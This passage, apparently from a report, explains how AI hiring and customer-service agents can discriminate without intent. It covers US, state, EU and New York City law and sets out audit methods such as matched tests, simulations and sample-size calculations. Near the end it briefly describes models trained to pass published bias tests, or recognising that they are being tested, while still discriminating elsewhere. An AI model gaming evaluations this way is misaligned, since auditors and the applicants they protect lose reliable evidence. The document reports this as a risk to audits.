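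It can be hard to establish even that an AI took part in a decision, because applicants can't tell from a rejection which software features the employer had switched on. In 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had failed to get a promotion at the software company Intuit after a video interview on HireVue's platform. The complaint alleged that HireVue's automated system works less well for deaf people and for speakers of some dialects. HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI assessment in that interview. Workday is now making much the same argument about most of the people who joined the suit against it.

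### Why real decisions rarely reveal their cause

Laboratory experiments leave out much of what caused the disparities in these cases. If Lambrecht and Tucker had tested their ad on a simulated platform with no rival advertisers, men and women would have seen it equally often. A test that gave the hospital algorithm matched patients with identical costs would have found no racial bias, because the bias came from differences in cost between equally sick patients. Only data from real use could show how many people these mechanisms affected.

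In real use, several causes act at once. An older applicant's rejection could be due to the software's score, to a recruiter who ignored the score, or to the applicant pool for that job. Ali and colleagues could separate some of the causes in ad delivery because anyone can buy an ad and change its picture. Obermeyer and colleagues had a hospital's complete records, including those of patients the algorithm had passed over, but an employer has no such records for the people it rejected.

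*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) used a large company's past applications to compare two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. The first, a conventional algorithm, picked the applicants most like earlier successful ones. It chose better candidates than the company's human recruiters had, but far fewer Black and Hispanic ones. The second gave extra credit to kinds of applicants it had little data on. It also chose better candidates than the recruiters had, and more Black and Hispanic ones. This supports the theory that too little exploration harms groups with a short record. But neither algorithm made real decisions, and the researchers had to use statistics to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done.

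A company may replace a hiring agent's underlying model, rewrite its prompt or clear its memory within months, before anyone knows which hires were successful, so data from different months may in effect describe different systems. When shopping or recruiting agents from several companies deal with one another, each company usually has only its own agent's log. One seller's agent might offer a group of buyers slightly worse terms, and another might answer them more slowly. Neither log would look alarming, and the total disadvantage would appear only in the buyers' own records, which nobody has combined.

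## How to audit a deployed agent system for discrimination

An audit is an organised check of whether a system treats groups unequally, and why. Either the company that runs the agent or an outsider can carry it out. The company can collect evidence that rejected applicants usually lack, because it can record every decision, run the same application twice and switch off one part of the system at a time. The law partly determines what an audit must establish, and American law on discrimination without intent changed considerably in 2025 and 2026.

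### American law when nobody intended the result

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against discrimination at work. A disparate impact claim under it has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes one group to do worse.
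2. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

An audit can produce evidence on each step. For the first, it can identify which part of the system produces the gap. This is hard when several agents contribute to a decision, though the statute lets a court treat the whole process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. For the second, an auditor can compare the agent's scores with later performance in the job. Evidence for the third may be easier to get than it was with written exams, because an employer can rerun last month's applications with a different prompt and see whether the gap shrinks.

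Federal agencies have largely stopped applying this test. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to move away from disparate impact. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then told its staff to close by the end of September nearly all charges that alleged only unintentional discrimination. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. In its view, a practice should create liability only if it suggests that the employer probably discriminated on purpose. It also concluded that the employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

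Most emergent discrimination would pass that test. An employer could argue that choosing people who resemble successful past hires is rational, even if the agent's preference began with a few hires who succeeded by luck.

The opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. Applicants can still sue, as the Workday plaintiffs have, but they can expect little help from the EEOC. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists who would have worked on such cases. Its plan to rescind the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In October 2026, the Supreme Court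 agreed to hear a school admissions dispute that could also affect disparate-impact law in employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

In lending, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer provides for disparate impact claims, as of 21 July 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 64,500 comments on the change, most of them opposed (Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, 2026). Two organisations challenged it in court on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

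Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out that a lender can still be liable for intentional discrimination if it adopts a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic. It is unclear how this applies when an agent finds a proxy by itself, since nobody adopted the proxy for that purpose.

### State rules that remain

States have kept or added their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, give employers a direct reason to audit by making their bias testing, or failure to test, relevant evidence in discrimination cases.

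Two more sets of rules take effect on 1 January 2027. California's come from its privacy law. Colorado's come from a law that replaced the state's 2024 AI Act on 14 May 2026, before the older act had ever taken effect, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two:

| | California | Colorado |
| --- | --- | --- |
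| Who has to comply | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in revenue | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits |
| Which systems | Those that decide without real human involvement | Those that make, guide or assist a decision and materially influence it |
| Notice before use | Detailed | Brief |
| After a decision | Access to how the system reached it | Explanation if the outcome is adverse |
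| Ways to challenge it | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Correction of wrong personal data, and human review |

When the screening agent ranks applicants and a recruiter makes the final choice, Colorado's law applies if the ranking affects who gets an interview. California's law doesn't apply if the recruiter understands the ranking, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to depart from it.

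These duties help individuals understand or challenge a decision, but a rejected applicant can't see a pattern across groups from one explanation. One of California's exceptions comes closer to requiring a test for bias. An employer needn't offer an opt-out if it uses the system only to assess ability to do the job and the system doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception would want evidence that it meets both conditions.

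### Europe and New York City

Indirect discrimination in European Union law doesn't require intent. A neutral criterion is justified only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and "necessary" is a much stricter standard than "convenient or helpful". Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anybody complains. It classes systems for hiring, managing workers and assessing credit as high-risk. Developers of these systems have to examine training data for bias, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Employers that use the systems have to monitor them and keep the logs for at least six months. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December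 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit. A company planning an audit should confirm which date applies, though the ban on indirect discrimination applies regardless of the date.

Unlike most places, New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools by law. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and their ratios by sex and race, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't cover age or disability.

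Few employers appear to have complied. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The missing reports don't prove violations, because an employer may decide that its tool falls outside the law and doesn't have to explain why. The city's own checks were weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

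Even full compliance would miss much of the discrimination in the earlier experiments. An agent can sort groups into different jobs while selecting them at equal rates overall, and an annual calculation can miss changes in an agent that learns every day.

### Matched tests that start from the same memory

A matched test is the easiest way to start, provided that it uses the agent's real instructions, job descriptions and tools. If the agent has a memory and reads an application under the name Emily and then again under the name Lakisha, the second decision may be a reaction to the first. To prevent this, the auditor can save a copy of the agent's memory and restore it before the agent reads each version of the application.

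The same method can help locate a bias. Morla and colleagues define the disparity at one component as the change in its output when only the group cue entering that component changes. If one agent finds candidates, another scores them and a third ranks them, the auditor could change the name only in the file that the scoring agent reads. If the final ranking then changes by more than the noise floor, the scoring agent is responding to the name. The effects of the separate changes may not add up to the effect of changing the name everywhere, since one agent can cancel or repeat another's effect.

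A test that finds no discrimination is informative only if it could have detected it. Morla and colleagues checked this by adding a large known disparity to the scores, which their test detected. An auditor should also add the smallest disparity that would matter to the company, because a test that catches a ten-point penalty might miss a two-point penalty.

Matched tests will miss a neutral rule that hurts one group. They also cover the agent only as it was when the auditor copied its memory, so a bias it learns a month later won't appear.

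### Letting the agent learn about invented groups

An auditor can test what an agent might learn in use by giving a fresh copy of it several hundred simulated applicants from invented groups that all succeed equally often. The copy should receive results as slowly as it would in real use. The auditor then compares the groups' selection rates for each job, repeats the run many times, and does the same with random assignment as a baseline.

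Suppose that in each of 20 runs, an agent gives one of two groups 70% of the interviews and the other 30%, but each group is the favourite in ten runs. Each group then averages 50%, which suggests that the model has no fixed preference. But a company that deploys one agent with one memory gets only one of these runs, so its applicants face a gap of 40 percentage points. If either group were the favourite in 15 or more runs, the auditor should suspect a fixed preference, because a split that lopsided would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

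An agent that ignores its results would pass this test without being good at hiring. The simulation should therefore include a qualification that predicts success and is equally common in both groups, such as a certificate. A good agent will learn to prefer people with the certificate and won't develop a preference between the groups.

Runs with invented groups can't reveal stereotypes that a model has already learned about real groups, so the auditor needs a second series with real group labels. Both series can mislead if the agent recognises that it is being tested, or if real results depend on things the simulation leaves out, such as how a manager treats new employees.

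### Counting who receives which action

Suppose an agent handles requests for help from customers and decides which of them to help in person and which to send to a help page. At first it can't see which of two groups a customer belongs to. Then an update adds a group label to every request. The company's log contains 1,000 requests from before the update and 1,000 from after it:

| | Helped before labels | Helped after labels |
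| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 300 of 500 (60%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |
| Group B | 300 of 500 (60%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |
| Total | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

A manager who watches only the total will see no change, as with some models' compliments in Lee's simulation. After the update, the ratio of the selection rates is 48/72, or 0.67, well below four-fifths. Chance can't plausibly explain the 24-percentage-point gap, because the gap would typically be around three points if both groups had the same underlying rate.

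The auditor needs the column from before the update to show that something changed. If group B had also received only 240 of 500 before the update, the labels wouldn't be the cause, and the auditor would have to look for a proxy or for differences in what the two groups ask for. Even with the figures above, customers' requests may have changed when the labels appeared. Comparing the groups within each type of request would help rule this out.

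Smaller gaps need far more data. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate and d is the gap. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d. For a gap of five percentage points near a rate of 60%, this gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.0025, or about 1,500 cases per group.

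| Gap near a 60% rate | Cases needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 24 points | 65 |
| 10 points | 380 |
| 5 points | 1,500 |
| 2 points | 9,400 |
| 1 point | 38,000 |

A five-point gap, such as 62.5% against 57.5%, gives a ratio of 0.92 and easily passes the four-fifths rule. But for every 1,500 people in the lower-rate group who ask for help, 75 fewer get it than in the other group. If one group makes up a tenth of the customers, detecting this gap takes about 840 cases from the smaller group and 7,500 from the larger.

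Matched tests need fewer cases because the two versions of an application differ only in the group cue. If changing the cue turns a yes into a no in 10% of pairs and a no into a yes in 5%, the gap is again five points, but about 470 pairs are enough to detect it.

The formula assumes that cases are independent. Cases that share a memory aren't, because one early success can influence hundreds of later decisions. A log of 3,000 decisions by one learning agent may therefore contain much less evidence about how the agent generally behaves than 3,000 decisions by fresh copies.

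Logs can also record how an agent handled a case. Xu and colleagues recorded every tool that their chest X-ray agent called and what the tool returned. In one set of cases, the agent was more likely to repeatedly call the tool that locates a described finding in the image if the patient was older. They suggest that questions about older patients may take more effort. They also compare how often the agent uses a tool for each group, to separate unequal use of the tool from unequal results when the agent uses it. In hiring, such a log could show that an agent runs extra background checks on one group, even if both groups are selected at the same rate.

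A log covers only what the company chose to record. If it lists the people the agent helped but leaves out those it ignored, the auditor can't calculate what share of each group the agent helped. The log also can't include people who never applied for a job because the agent never showed it to them.

### Running the whole system

A component's bias score is a poor predictor of the whole system's behavior, so the auditor also needs to run a batch of matched applications through the complete system, with the same number of agents as in deployment. This detects disparities that arise when agents influence one another, but it doesn't identify their source.

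Removing or replacing agents can help identify which ones cause the discrimination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of ten agents can be on or off, there are 1,024 versions of the system. A practical compromise is to test the complete system and then ten versions that each lack one agent. This can miss duplicated biases, because if two agents mark down the same group and either can reject an applicant alone, removing only one of them will change nothing.

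These tests also can't include other companies' agents unless those companies cooperate, so the tests would miss a disparity like the one in the career ad's auctions.

### Following outcomes over time

A company should keep monitoring selection rates after the initial tests, since the agent, the applicants and the labour market all change. But frequent checks create false alarms. If the company tests each week's cases separately and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one in a year even if the agent treats everybody equally. Requiring evidence that would arise by chance only once in 1,000 checks reduces the yearly chance to about 5%, but the company will then take longer to notice a real problem.

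An employer also needs to find out whether the agent is rejecting qualified people, for example by interviewing a random sample of those it rejected. In the hiring example at the start, the agent rejected 60 people from group A, of whom 14 were qualified, and 72 from group B, of whom 23 were qualified. A large enough sample would show that 23% of the rejected people in group A were qualified, compared with 32% in group B, so group B probably faced a higher standard. By the same kind of calculation as above, detecting this difference reliably would take about 420 interviews per group. A large employer could spread them over a year, but a small one couldn't afford them.

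The interviewers should judge these applicants on something other than the agent's goal. Otherwise, the audit will repeat any mistake in that goal, such as the hospital algorithm's use of cost.

### Choosing a remedy

**Hiding the labels** is easy and sometimes enough, as it was for the agents that split into factions only when they could see one another's model names. With real applicants, proxies can still reveal the group. Suppose five features are each twice as common in one group as in the other, and are unrelated within each group. If the groups are equally large, the odds that somebody with all five belongs to the first group are 2⁵ to 1, a probability of 97%. An auditor can check for proxies by training a simple model to predict the group from the file without its labels. If that model predicts well, the agent could too, though this doesn't prove that it does. The company still has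 to give the auditor access to the labels, because the next audit would be impossible without them.

Rewarding exploration helps when an agent has stopped choosing people from a group too early. The variety bonus in Wu and colleagues' hiring game worked, but it required the agent to consider each applicant's group. A lottery among applicants whose scores differ by less than the noise would give neglected groups some chances without using group membership. If the lottery filled 10 of 100 places with people who had a 60% chance of success instead of 70%, the employer would lose one good hire on average. The lottery won't help people whose scores the agent has already pushed too low to enter it.

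If the goal causes the disparity, the company has to change the goal. An employer could replace "stays for two years" with a measure of how well people do the job. But such measures often come from managers, who may round up the ratings of people they know, as in Greenwald and Pettigrew's example. The company therefore needs to audit the new goal before the agent starts to pursue it.

Clearing an agent's memory removes hasty lessons along with useful ones, but leaves any bias in the underlying model intact. The agent may also relearn similar hasty lessons. The greedy chooser in the theoretical example would be just as likely to ignore one group after every reset. If it picked its first group at random each time, regular resets would at least keep the same group from being ignored permanently. The company should save the old memory before clearing it, because an auditor or a court may need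 it.

Human review can correct individual mistakes, particularly if reviewers have the time and authority to disagree with the agent. But a reviewer who sees the agent's score first may just accept it. One who learns from the agent's record may absorb its bias, as people did in Bai and colleagues' experiment after only watching somebody else's choices. Reviewers could instead judge a sample of applications before seeing the scores. The company could then compare their judgements with the agent's by group, although a disagreement doesn't show which of them is right.

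In the United States, correcting a disparity can lead to a lawsuit. New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it, because the city feared a disparate impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for that fear. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if it is made to alter the racial balance. A company therefore takes less legal risk if it corrects an agent before using it, and for a reason that would apply whichever group benefited, such as evidence that the agent's scores don't predict performance.

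### Missing data and limited access

Many companies don't know which groups their applicants belong to. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted in December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. Those reports covered employees, so they could not show selection rates among applicants. Companies still have a separate duty to keep data about applicants, and in June the government renewed its approval of that data collection until mid-2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). That duty comes from the guidelines that the EEOC plans to rescind in part.

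If applicants don't state their race, an auditor can estimate it from names and addresses, but errors in these estimates make the gap between groups in the agent's decisions look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large, the estimate is right 80% of the time for each, and the mistakes are unrelated to the agent's decisions. A real gap of ten percentage points will then appear as six, because each estimated group contains some people from the other, and detecting it will take almost three times as many cases as it would if race were known.

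Collecting group data creates risks, since a leak could expose applicants' race or health. European data protection law restricts its use, though the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use it, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias. A company can store group data separately from applications and give the auditor only the counts needed for the audit. In a small office, even a count can identify somebody, so auditors may have to combine counts from several months or locations.

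An outside auditor's access determines which tests they can run. Somebody who can only submit applications can run a matched test, but can't copy the agent's memory or replay one component. Employers often can't either, because they rent the agent from a vendor. Before they sign the contract, while they still have some leverage, they can negotiate for notice of updates, a test copy of the system and access to its logs. If the vendor chooses the auditor, the cases and which results to publish, the audit provides much weaker evidence.

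### Updates, cost and tests that models learn to pass

An update to the model, prompt or tools can make an audit out of date. Suppose an employer handles 200 applications a month from each of two groups, and so needs seven and a half months of logs to detect a five-point gap. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the employer will never collect enough data on any one version. It could ask the vendor to keep the model fixed for longer, but it would then miss improvements, including ones that reduce bias. It could instead run the same matched tests before every update and use the logs to look for larger gaps.

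The tests vary widely in cost. Morla and colleagues report that their test costs less than ten dollars per model. They also cite research that reached a target accuracy with up to 40 times fewer queries than a conventional sampling method. Testing agents that work through many steps costs more. Morla and colleagues mention one evaluation that spent nearly $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or about $1.84 each. At that price, 3,000 runs of a complete system would cost about $5,500. Salaries for the people who build the simulation and examine the results would probably cost much more.

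Developers can also train a model to pass a published test. The model might learn to treat Emily and Lakisha equally in short profiles while still discriminating in longer applications with less familiar names. Morla and colleagues keep some of their cases secret and publish a commitment that lets a third party audit those cases without seeing them. They also include a canary, a marker that can help show whether a model has trained on the test material. These measures make the answers harder to memorise, but a model could still recognise the general form of a bias test. Auditors can reduce that risk by building new cases from the employer's recent applications, with the real prompts and the usual mixture of relevant and irrelevant detail.

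### The case for lighter duties

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado will finish its rules only shortly before they take effect and hasn't published any estimate of what they will cost. The state's attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise doesn't bind future decisions. The Chamber asks for at least twelve months to comply, or for staged deadlines and a chance to correct mistakes. The request for more time is reasonable because a company can't usefully test a learning agent in a few weeks, especially when the test depends on results that take a long time to appear.

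The Office of Legal Counsel makes a more basic objection, that nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so liability for unequal results pushes employers towards quotas. This is a real risk if an audit reports only a ratio, because employers could raise the ratio by choosing people by group and leave the faulty test in place. The risk is smaller if the audit also examines whether the agent's scores predict performance. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that screening devices should still be judged under civil rights law by whether they measure what the job requires. An employer can check this without aiming for any particular mix of hires.

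Heavy duties on automated screening could also lead employers to return to human screening, which is harder to test and may be no fairer. Applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment reported less gender discrimination from the AI interviewer than from human ones, so a rule that applied only to automated decisions could discourage the less discriminatory option.

The sample sizes are a reason to give small employers lighter duties. A business with 40 applicants a year has no realistic chance of detecting a five-point gap, so calculating its selection rates every year would cost money and reveal almost nothing. Its vendor may handle millions of applications and could detect much smaller gaps by combining data from many customers. The vendor would have to report results separately for different jobs and types of employer, because one customer's bias against a group could cancel out another's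 bias in favour of that group. Small employers could then be responsible mainly for keeping logs, passing on the data the vendor needs, and checking any instructions they add themselves.
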